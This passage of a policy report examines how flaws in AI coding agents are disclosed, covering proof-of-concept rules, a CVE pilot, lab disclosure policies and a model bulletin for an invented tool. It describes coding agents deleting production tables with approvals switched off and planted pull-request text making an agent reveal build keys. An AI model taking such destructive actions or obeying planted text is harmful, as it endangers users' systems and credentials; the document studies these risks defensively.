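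Waiting for evidence of exploitation saves less work than it used to, at least for some companies. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. People still reviewed the AI-written fixes he described, but about 80% needed no changes. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects said automation helped them much less, so there is still a strong case for limiting what they have to read.

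### Would a proof of concept filter reports as well?

Requiring evidence of real attacks before publishing would shorten the queue, but it would remove true reports as readily as false ones. Such a rule depends on what attackers have done and when somebody noticed, rather than on whether the flaw exists. If publication had required a listing in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, users would have seen none of the CVE records that Claude Code had by mid-2026.

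A proof of concept directly tests whether a reported flaw can be exploited. Several speakers at the forum wanted researchers to supply one, including Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, who said that researchers should confirm a finding before submitting it, not just forward a model's output. Nobody can demonstrate an attack on a function that doesn't exist, so requiring a proof of concept would stop some of the worst reports and add little work for researchers who have already confirmed their findings.

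Requiring a proof of concept wouldn't stop all invalid reports. AI tools now write proofs of concept too, and participants listed checking these among their new burdens. A script can run correctly but prove only that users can damage their own files. With coding tools, the dispute is often over whether the user authorised the damage, as it was between Anthropic and Wiz over GhostApproval.

Some checks can come before anyone runs the demonstration. Jessy Ayala's team at the University of California, Irvine, is developing MINT, a tool that looks for the files and functions mentioned in a report and checks the claimed severity against the project's security policy. It then writes a summary for a maintainer, who makes the decision.

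The demand for proof can also exclude real flaws. A triager who tries an attack ten times will usually reject it if it succeeds only 1% of the time. GitHub at first failed to reproduce the theft of Copilot's keys, though it later paid for the report. For an agent, a useful proof needs to give the number of attempts and successes, the model and the settings. Three successes in 300 recorded attempts would show that the attack works and that ten attempts are too few to test it.

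Requiring a proof of concept would let through more reports than requiring evidence of real attacks, and somebody would have to check them. The forum produced no figures on how many bad reports a proof-of-concept requirement would stop. It is still the better condition for taking a report seriously, because a researcher can meet it without anyone being attacked.

### Recording hazards as well as harm

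Some schemes record dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about AI and sorts it into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could. *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* is the monitor's entry on the flaw that Wiz found in six coding tools.

The monitor labels GhostApproval an incident because, according to an explanation marked as AI-generated, the flaw directly harms property by letting malicious projects run code without authorisation. But the entry describes only a discovery by researchers, not an attack, so "hazard" would have been the better label. The entry also lists harm to reputation and human rights, with no example of either. The OECD says the monitor's information doesn't represent its official views.

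Because of this mistake, anyone who uses the monitor to count harm will count a laboratory demonstration the same way as a theft. It also gives vendors an easy reason to dismiss the entry. Still, the monitor recorded that the flaw affected six assistants, at a time when some of their makers had published nothing. The summary doesn't name the tools or the fixed versions, so users would need more information to protect themselves.

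The CRA also lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability or a near miss to a CSIRT or ENISA, whether or not attackers have exploited the vulnerability. A CSIRT may deal with mandatory reports first. A voluntary report creates no new obligations for the person who makes it. However, the reporting platform isn't ready for voluntary reports. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), updated on 15 October, leaves them to a future phase.

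CVE records already handle the distinction fairly well, because CISA can change its assessment of exploitation without a new record. For example, the record for Flowise's flaw was useful to owners months before the first known attacks.

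## Proposals for disclosing flaws in agentic software

The European and American schemes leave most flaws in coding tools to their makers until somebody exploits them. Several proposals would release information earlier and address different gaps: flaws that are never given an identifying number, reports that reach only one of the affected vendors, dangerous setups inside a single company, and notices too vague to act on.

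### The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies

AI companies may find flaws in other people's software faster than the usual process can assign CVE numbers. A CVE Program pilot would let frontier AI companies assign numbers to those flaws themselves. The pilot lasts six months, after which the Program will review the results and workload and decide whether to continue, change or end it. The published terms list no participants or start date.

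A participant must supply reproducible evidence, and a person must validate each finding. The participant must notify the supplier before publishing and explain that it can get a CVE number from a CNA of its choice. If the supplier isn't a CNA and no other CNA acts within 72 hours, the AI company can assign the number and publish the CVE record.

The 72-hour limit is better read as settling who assigns a flaw its number than when the public learns of it. It would work poorly as a disclosure deadline, since few small projects could fix a flaw in three days. Participants must also minimize avoidable exposure of unfixed flaws, so publishing on the fourth day without a fix would be hard to justify.

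Like the wider CNA scopes described earlier, the pilot would mainly help with small projects, because participants can't assign CVE IDs to flaws in products from suppliers that are CNAs. It wouldn't have changed the outcome of most of the disputes described so far.

The CVE Program asks participants to record the configurations, exposure and login requirements that an attack depends on, but many records for coding tools give only a version range. Following this recommendation would improve records for coding agents, regardless of who assigns the CVE number.

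Another term, which could work against users, bars participants from assigning a number if the attack needs an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security. This would exclude attacks that matter only in a laboratory, but a vendor could also describe a common setup as unsupported, as Anthropic came close to doing with its security review action. The pilot also asks participants to assess how people are likely to deploy a product, and this assessment should outweigh the vendor's label.

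### What the labs promise about other people's software

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for disclosing flaws they find in other developers' software. Their promises about their own tools are weaker in some respects.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently gives maintainers 90 days before the company publishes. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details with defenders after 30 days if the flaw's severity is critical or high, and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a fix comes out. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. When a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and to publish once the deadline passes.

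OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, or if the vendor is unresponsive or hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence".

| | Flaws the company finds in others' software | Flaws others report in its own products |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's deadline for publishing | 90 days, falling to 30 or 45 in 2027 | None stated |
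| Anthropic on publishing without agreement | It may publish when the deadline passes | It asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation |
| OpenAI's deadline for publishing | None | None; it agrees a timeline with the researcher once a fix or mitigation exists |
| OpenAI on publishing without agreement | It may publish if the vendor is unresponsive or slow | It asks researchers to stay silent while it works on a fix |

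Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, to acknowledge reports about its own systems within three business days. It offers researchers credit in any public disclosure it chooses to make. The bug bounty rules that Anthropic published on 7 May 2026 don't mention CVE numbers or security bulletins.

Those bounty rules explain some earlier decisions. Anthropic may, at its discretion, pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, the same amount Guan received for the critical flaw in Claude Code Security Review. Anthropic also treats flaws in its GitHub actions as "non-core" unless they affect something more important. It warns that it will probably close a report about bypassing Claude Code's command approvals as a duplicate if a larger repair already under way would fix the bypass. Fixing many bypasses with one repair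 may be good engineering, but users would still need to know which versions were unsafe.

The rules also contain part of a threat model, which customers otherwise lack in published form. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and another program then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility and not a vulnerability. Customers could plan around this statement, but few will look for it in the terms of a bounty programme.

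Anthropic has also closed its separate disclosure programme to new reports and now sends everyone to the bug bounty. A single reporting channel is easier to find, but it also makes staff more likely to confuse whether to pay for a report with whether to act on it, as happened with Mindgard's report to Cursor.

OpenAI is more specific about CVE numbers. It generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that need action from users, and links public CVE entries to its advisories. It generally doesn't number flaws on its own servers, and it never numbers misconfigurations. An insecure default in Codex would therefore go without a number if OpenAI classed it as a misconfiguration, even though the CVE rules recommend treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities.

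OpenAI has a second bounty programme for safety problems. According to SecurityWeek, it accepts reports about the abuse of Codex and about flaws in MCP integrations, and pays up to $7,500. A researcher who uses planted text to make an agent misuse a connected service could reasonably report the flaw to either programme. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes model safety issues, so the choice could affect whether the flaw gets a CVE number.

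The companies have a reason to treat the two kinds of flaw differently. An outside finder needs a deadline because it can't repair the product itself, whereas a vendor can start work immediately. But users need the information in both cases, and a vendor has more to lose from publicity about its own product. If Anthropic had applied its 2027 targets to Claude Code Security Review, users would have heard about the flaw by November 2025, instead of from Guan in April 2026.

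### Five thousand reports and 629 fixes

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's outbound programme had led to reports of 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws. The findings had received 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and some had received both. Maintainers had fixed others without issuing an advisory. Anthropic describes all 5,087 flaws as "disclosed", but Coopersmith (2026) points out that this means reported to maintainers, not made public.

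Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of them. However, Anthropic reported 3,225 flaws, about 63% of those it sent to maintainers, without this outside review. Some maintainers ask for unreviewed reports, and *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that sends them to projects that opt in. Under the CVE pilot, a person would have to validate such a finding before Anthropic could assign it a CVE ID.

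Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a known fix. That share may rise, since many of the reports may have been recent, but it makes the 30-day target look ambitious. Shorter deadlines will make more unfixed flaws public unless maintainers work faster or get many extensions. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

For each finding in the programme, Anthropic also publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match. Vendors could do the same for flaws in their own tools. Anthropic said it knew about the second sandbox bypass and the symlink warning in Claude Code before outsiders reported them, and a list of hashes could have shown this. The dates on the list would need outside confirmation, though,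 because Anthropic takes them from its own records and they can be earlier than the day the hash was published.

### One report for several vendors

AIR had to contact four vendors separately about Plugin4Shell. Longpre and colleagues compared existing reporting forms and then built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system meant to reduce that work. It accepts reports of dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet, because it defines a flaw as anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects.

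The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions, whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't take the report. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. Optional fields include the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics from repeated tests and any plans to publish.

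FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients, such as coordinators, incident databases and the developers of the systems named in the report. The reporter chooses who receives the file, or downloads it and sends it by hand. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, so attackers have no central store of unfixed flaws to steal.

FLARE-AI would make it easier to notify every vendor that shares a flaw. Adversa AI could have used it to send its TrustFall report to Google, Cursor and GitHub with little extra effort, although it chose not to contact them partly on principle. FLARE-AI doesn't help much after a report is delivered. Vendors can still reject a well-organised report, and the system has no public disclosure route of its own, so users may never hear about the flaw.

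Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and CERT/CC. Security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found, and the team then fixed confusing terms and added missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage.

### Vultron and keeping track of a shared case

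When several vendors have a report, somebody has to track what each one is doing. Allen Householder of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute designed a formal model for this, called Vultron, in 2022, and Longpre and colleagues cite it as background to their work. Vultron describes a case as a set of states that can change separately, covering how each participant is handling the report, whether an agreement to stay silent is in force, and what has happened to the flaw.

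Plugin4Shell shows why a flaw that affects several vendors needs a separate status for each one. By mid-August 2026, two vendors had released fixes, one had refused to, and one had reported nothing. A shared record of each vendor's status would have helped a coordinator propose a publication date. Users would still need a bulletin, because the record is for the people handling the case.

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes FedTrust-CVDv2, a system that draws on Vultron but is stricter. Before a report or advisory leaves an organisation, software checks that an authorised person approved that exact text, for those recipients, based on the current evidence. If the evidence changes, the approval lapses. A private report to a vendor needs less evidence than a public advisory, so a finder doesn't have to prove everything before asking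 for help.

Syed and Khan tested the check on 675 constructed cases, and it accepted all 25 valid ones and rejected all 650 invalid ones. Removing any one safeguard let through between 25 and 75 invalid cases. These results are less impressive than they look, because the invalid cases were 25 versions each of 26 kinds of error, and the team wrote both the errors and the rules for catching them. The test shows that the program follows its rules, but it involved no live disclosures, and Syed and Khan say it doesn't establish that the system would make disclosure faster or reduce attacks.

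Governments are also trying to coordinate reports. The US programme Gold Eagle is an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

### A dangerous setup with no faulty product

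Products that each work as documented can still be dangerous in combination. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, call this an "agentic posture vulnerability". In their example, three developers at a company ran coding agents with command approvals switched off, on machines that held credentials that could reach production databases.

During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The developers had just made these temporary tables and planned to rebuild them, so the company lost no data and its reviewers judged the deletions authorised. But no control would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table. If either command had triggered an alert, the company would have found a harmless deletion and could have closed the alert without changing the setup.

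A setup qualifies as an agentic posture vulnerability if it meets four conditions:

1. It lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to a kind of task that the company approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can cause a serious effect.
4. That effect goes beyond what the agent was authorised to do, lacks a required check beforehand, or would leave too little evidence for the company to trace and control it.

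The company would keep a record of each one until it fixed the setup or formally accepted the risk. The record would list the agents, credentials and systems involved, how long they had been involved, what the agents were supposed to do, what they could actually do, and the supporting evidence. It would also name an owner, the change required and the proof needed to close the case. In the example, the company could make production access read-only by default and require separate approval before an agent changes the database's structure. It would then retest all three developers' configurations, because the danger could remain even if there were no further deletions.

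This position paper's only field evidence is one anonymised example whose underlying records are confidential. Salomon and colleagues, who work for Bluebear Security, say the example doesn't show how common such setups are. They also haven't tested whether keeping these records prevents harm. The fourth condition leaves a lot to judgment, because two security teams could disagree about which checks an agent requires.

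The proposal would still fill a gap inside companies, where a vulnerability scanner can report that every program is up to date while an agent has far too much access. But it gives an organisation only an internal record, which wouldn't warn the public or other companies with the same setup. If the danger comes partly from a vendor's default settings, users also need a public notice, and the vendor shouldn't be able to avoid one by attributing the problem to the customer's security posture.

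### A model bulletin for a build agent

A good public bulletin would let companies check a flaw against their own setups. The draft below describes a flaw in an invented tool, Acme Review, which reads proposed code changes in automated builds. The flaw resembles the one in Claude Code Security Review, but the versions, dates and results are made up.

| Field | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Summary | Text in a pull request can make Acme Review run commands that reveal the build's keys. Update to 2.4.0, check your workflow's settings and replace exposed keys. |
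| Identifier and dates | CVE number requested. Acme received the report on 2 March, released a fix on 20 March and published this notice on 23 March. |
| Harness versions | 1.6.0 to 2.3.4 are affected. Earlier versions: unknown. |
| Model versions | The attack worked with Model A, version of 15 January. Other models: unknown. |
| Default settings | The agent can run any command and read every key that the workflow provides. It doesn't run on outsiders' pull requests. |
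| Settings the attack requires | The owner has allowed the agent to run on outsiders' pull requests, and the workflow provides at least one key. |
| Credentials in reach | The model key, the GitHub token and any other secret that the workflow provides. |
| Success rate | 12 of 300 attempts on version 2.3.4 with Model A, with outsiders' pull requests allowed and other settings at their defaults. Rate for attackers who adapt their wording: unknown. |
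| Exploitation | Acme searched public pull requests and build logs from 1 February to 20 March for signs of the attack and found none. Earlier exploitation, and exploitation in private projects: unknown. |
| Fix | Version 2.4.0 keeps keys away from the agent's commands and limits it to reading code. The same attack failed in 300 attempts. The model may still follow planted text. |
| Pinned versions | A workflow that names an exact version or commit won't update itself. Find every such workflow, including those on older branches, and change it to 2.4.0. Then run it once and confirm the version in the log. |
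| If you can't update | Stop running the agent on outsiders' pull requests, or remove all secrets from its workflow. |
| Past exposure | If an affected version ran on outsiders' pull requests, replace every key it could reach, even if the logs show nothing unusual. |

The vendor notices described earlier rarely separate the harness from the model. Because the two are separated here, owners can see that the fix is in the harness and that switching to another model won't replace the update. A project that never runs the agent on strangers' code can see from the settings that the update is less urgent.

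A disclosure should give the number of attempts alongside the success rate, 4% in this case, so that readers can judge how much the trials prove. Even 300 failed attempts after the fix don't quite rule out an attack that works 1% of the time. The change to the harness is a better reason for owners to trust the fix, because the agent's commands no longer receive any keys they could reveal.

"Unknown" is also more useful than a blank, because when a bulletin doesn't mention exploitation, readers can't tell whether the vendor searched and found nothing or never looked. Acme states where it looked and for which dates, so the owner of a private project knows that nobody has checked the project's logs.

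### Would it cost too much?

Vendors already struggle with the number of reports, and a longer bulletin means more work for its writers and readers. At the CVE Program's July forum, Stig Palmquist, who works on a Perl software archive, warned that long AI-written reports make real findings harder to assess. Long bulletins could have the same effect.

Most of the draft wouldn't require new research, however. A vendor that has reproduced and fixed a flaw should already know the settings, the credentials the agent could access and the fixed version. The repeated trials would take the most work, since testing five models in four configurations, 300 times each, would require 6,000 runs. The vendor could test one common configuration and mark the rest as unknown, and it shouldn't delay an urgent notice to finish the trials. A volunteer project could publish just the summary, affected versions,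 required settings and fix.

Some of the work vendors put into writing disclosures would replace work that customers now do. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the forum that poor information about affected products leads to false alarms and manual checking. Ray Carney of Tenable said that a company can't decide what to fix first from a CVE record alone, because it also needs to know whether attackers can reach the flaw in its own systems. If a vendor states the required settings, thousands of customers don't each have to work them out.

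The objection that a full notice takes too much work is valid for minor flaws. Acme shouldn't fill in 13 fields about a weakness that exposes nothing important when a line in the release notes would be enough. A flaw that could let outsiders steal keys justifies the full notice.

### Would it help attackers?

Attackers can learn from the draft which settings to look for, and some owners won't have updated when it appears. Attackers could search public workflows for old versions of Acme Review. This is a real risk, particularly because users often pin the tool to one version.

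The draft leaves out the planted text and the command that reveals the keys. Acme could also wait before publishing more technical details. For flaws in other people's software, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix. In the exploitation field, Acme could name the kinds of log it searched without giving the exact search terms, which attackers might use to avoid detection.

Withholding the affected settings would protect much less, because attackers can still compare the old and new versions. It would also leave owners unable to tell whether they need to act. If another vendor's tool still has the same flaw, as happened with Plugin4Shell, Acme could publish the summary, the fixed version and the precautions first, then describe the cause when the other vendor is ready or a shared deadline passes.

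### What if the model changes without a version number?

A company that hosts a model can change it without changing its name. Longpre and colleagues note that users of hosted software often can't see which version they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after the provider has fixed it. If Acme buys access to another company's model, it may not know about a change either, so its 4% figure could be out of date within a week.

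The bulletin should therefore give the model's name and the test dates, or only the dates if there is no version, as Amazon did for Kiro Web. If Acme can't tell which model answered, it should write "unknown" for the name. Acme could also keep the 300 attempts as an automated test, repeat them regularly and update the bulletin if the result changes much.

Dates don't solve the problem if the only repair is a change to the model or its instructions, because no version a customer installs would be reliably safe and a later change to the model could bring the flaw back. Acme should describe such a flaw as "reduced in tests on 20 March", not "fixed", and keep advising owners to remove keys from the workflow. To announce a lasting fix, a company would have to put a limit in the harness, where customers can check the version.
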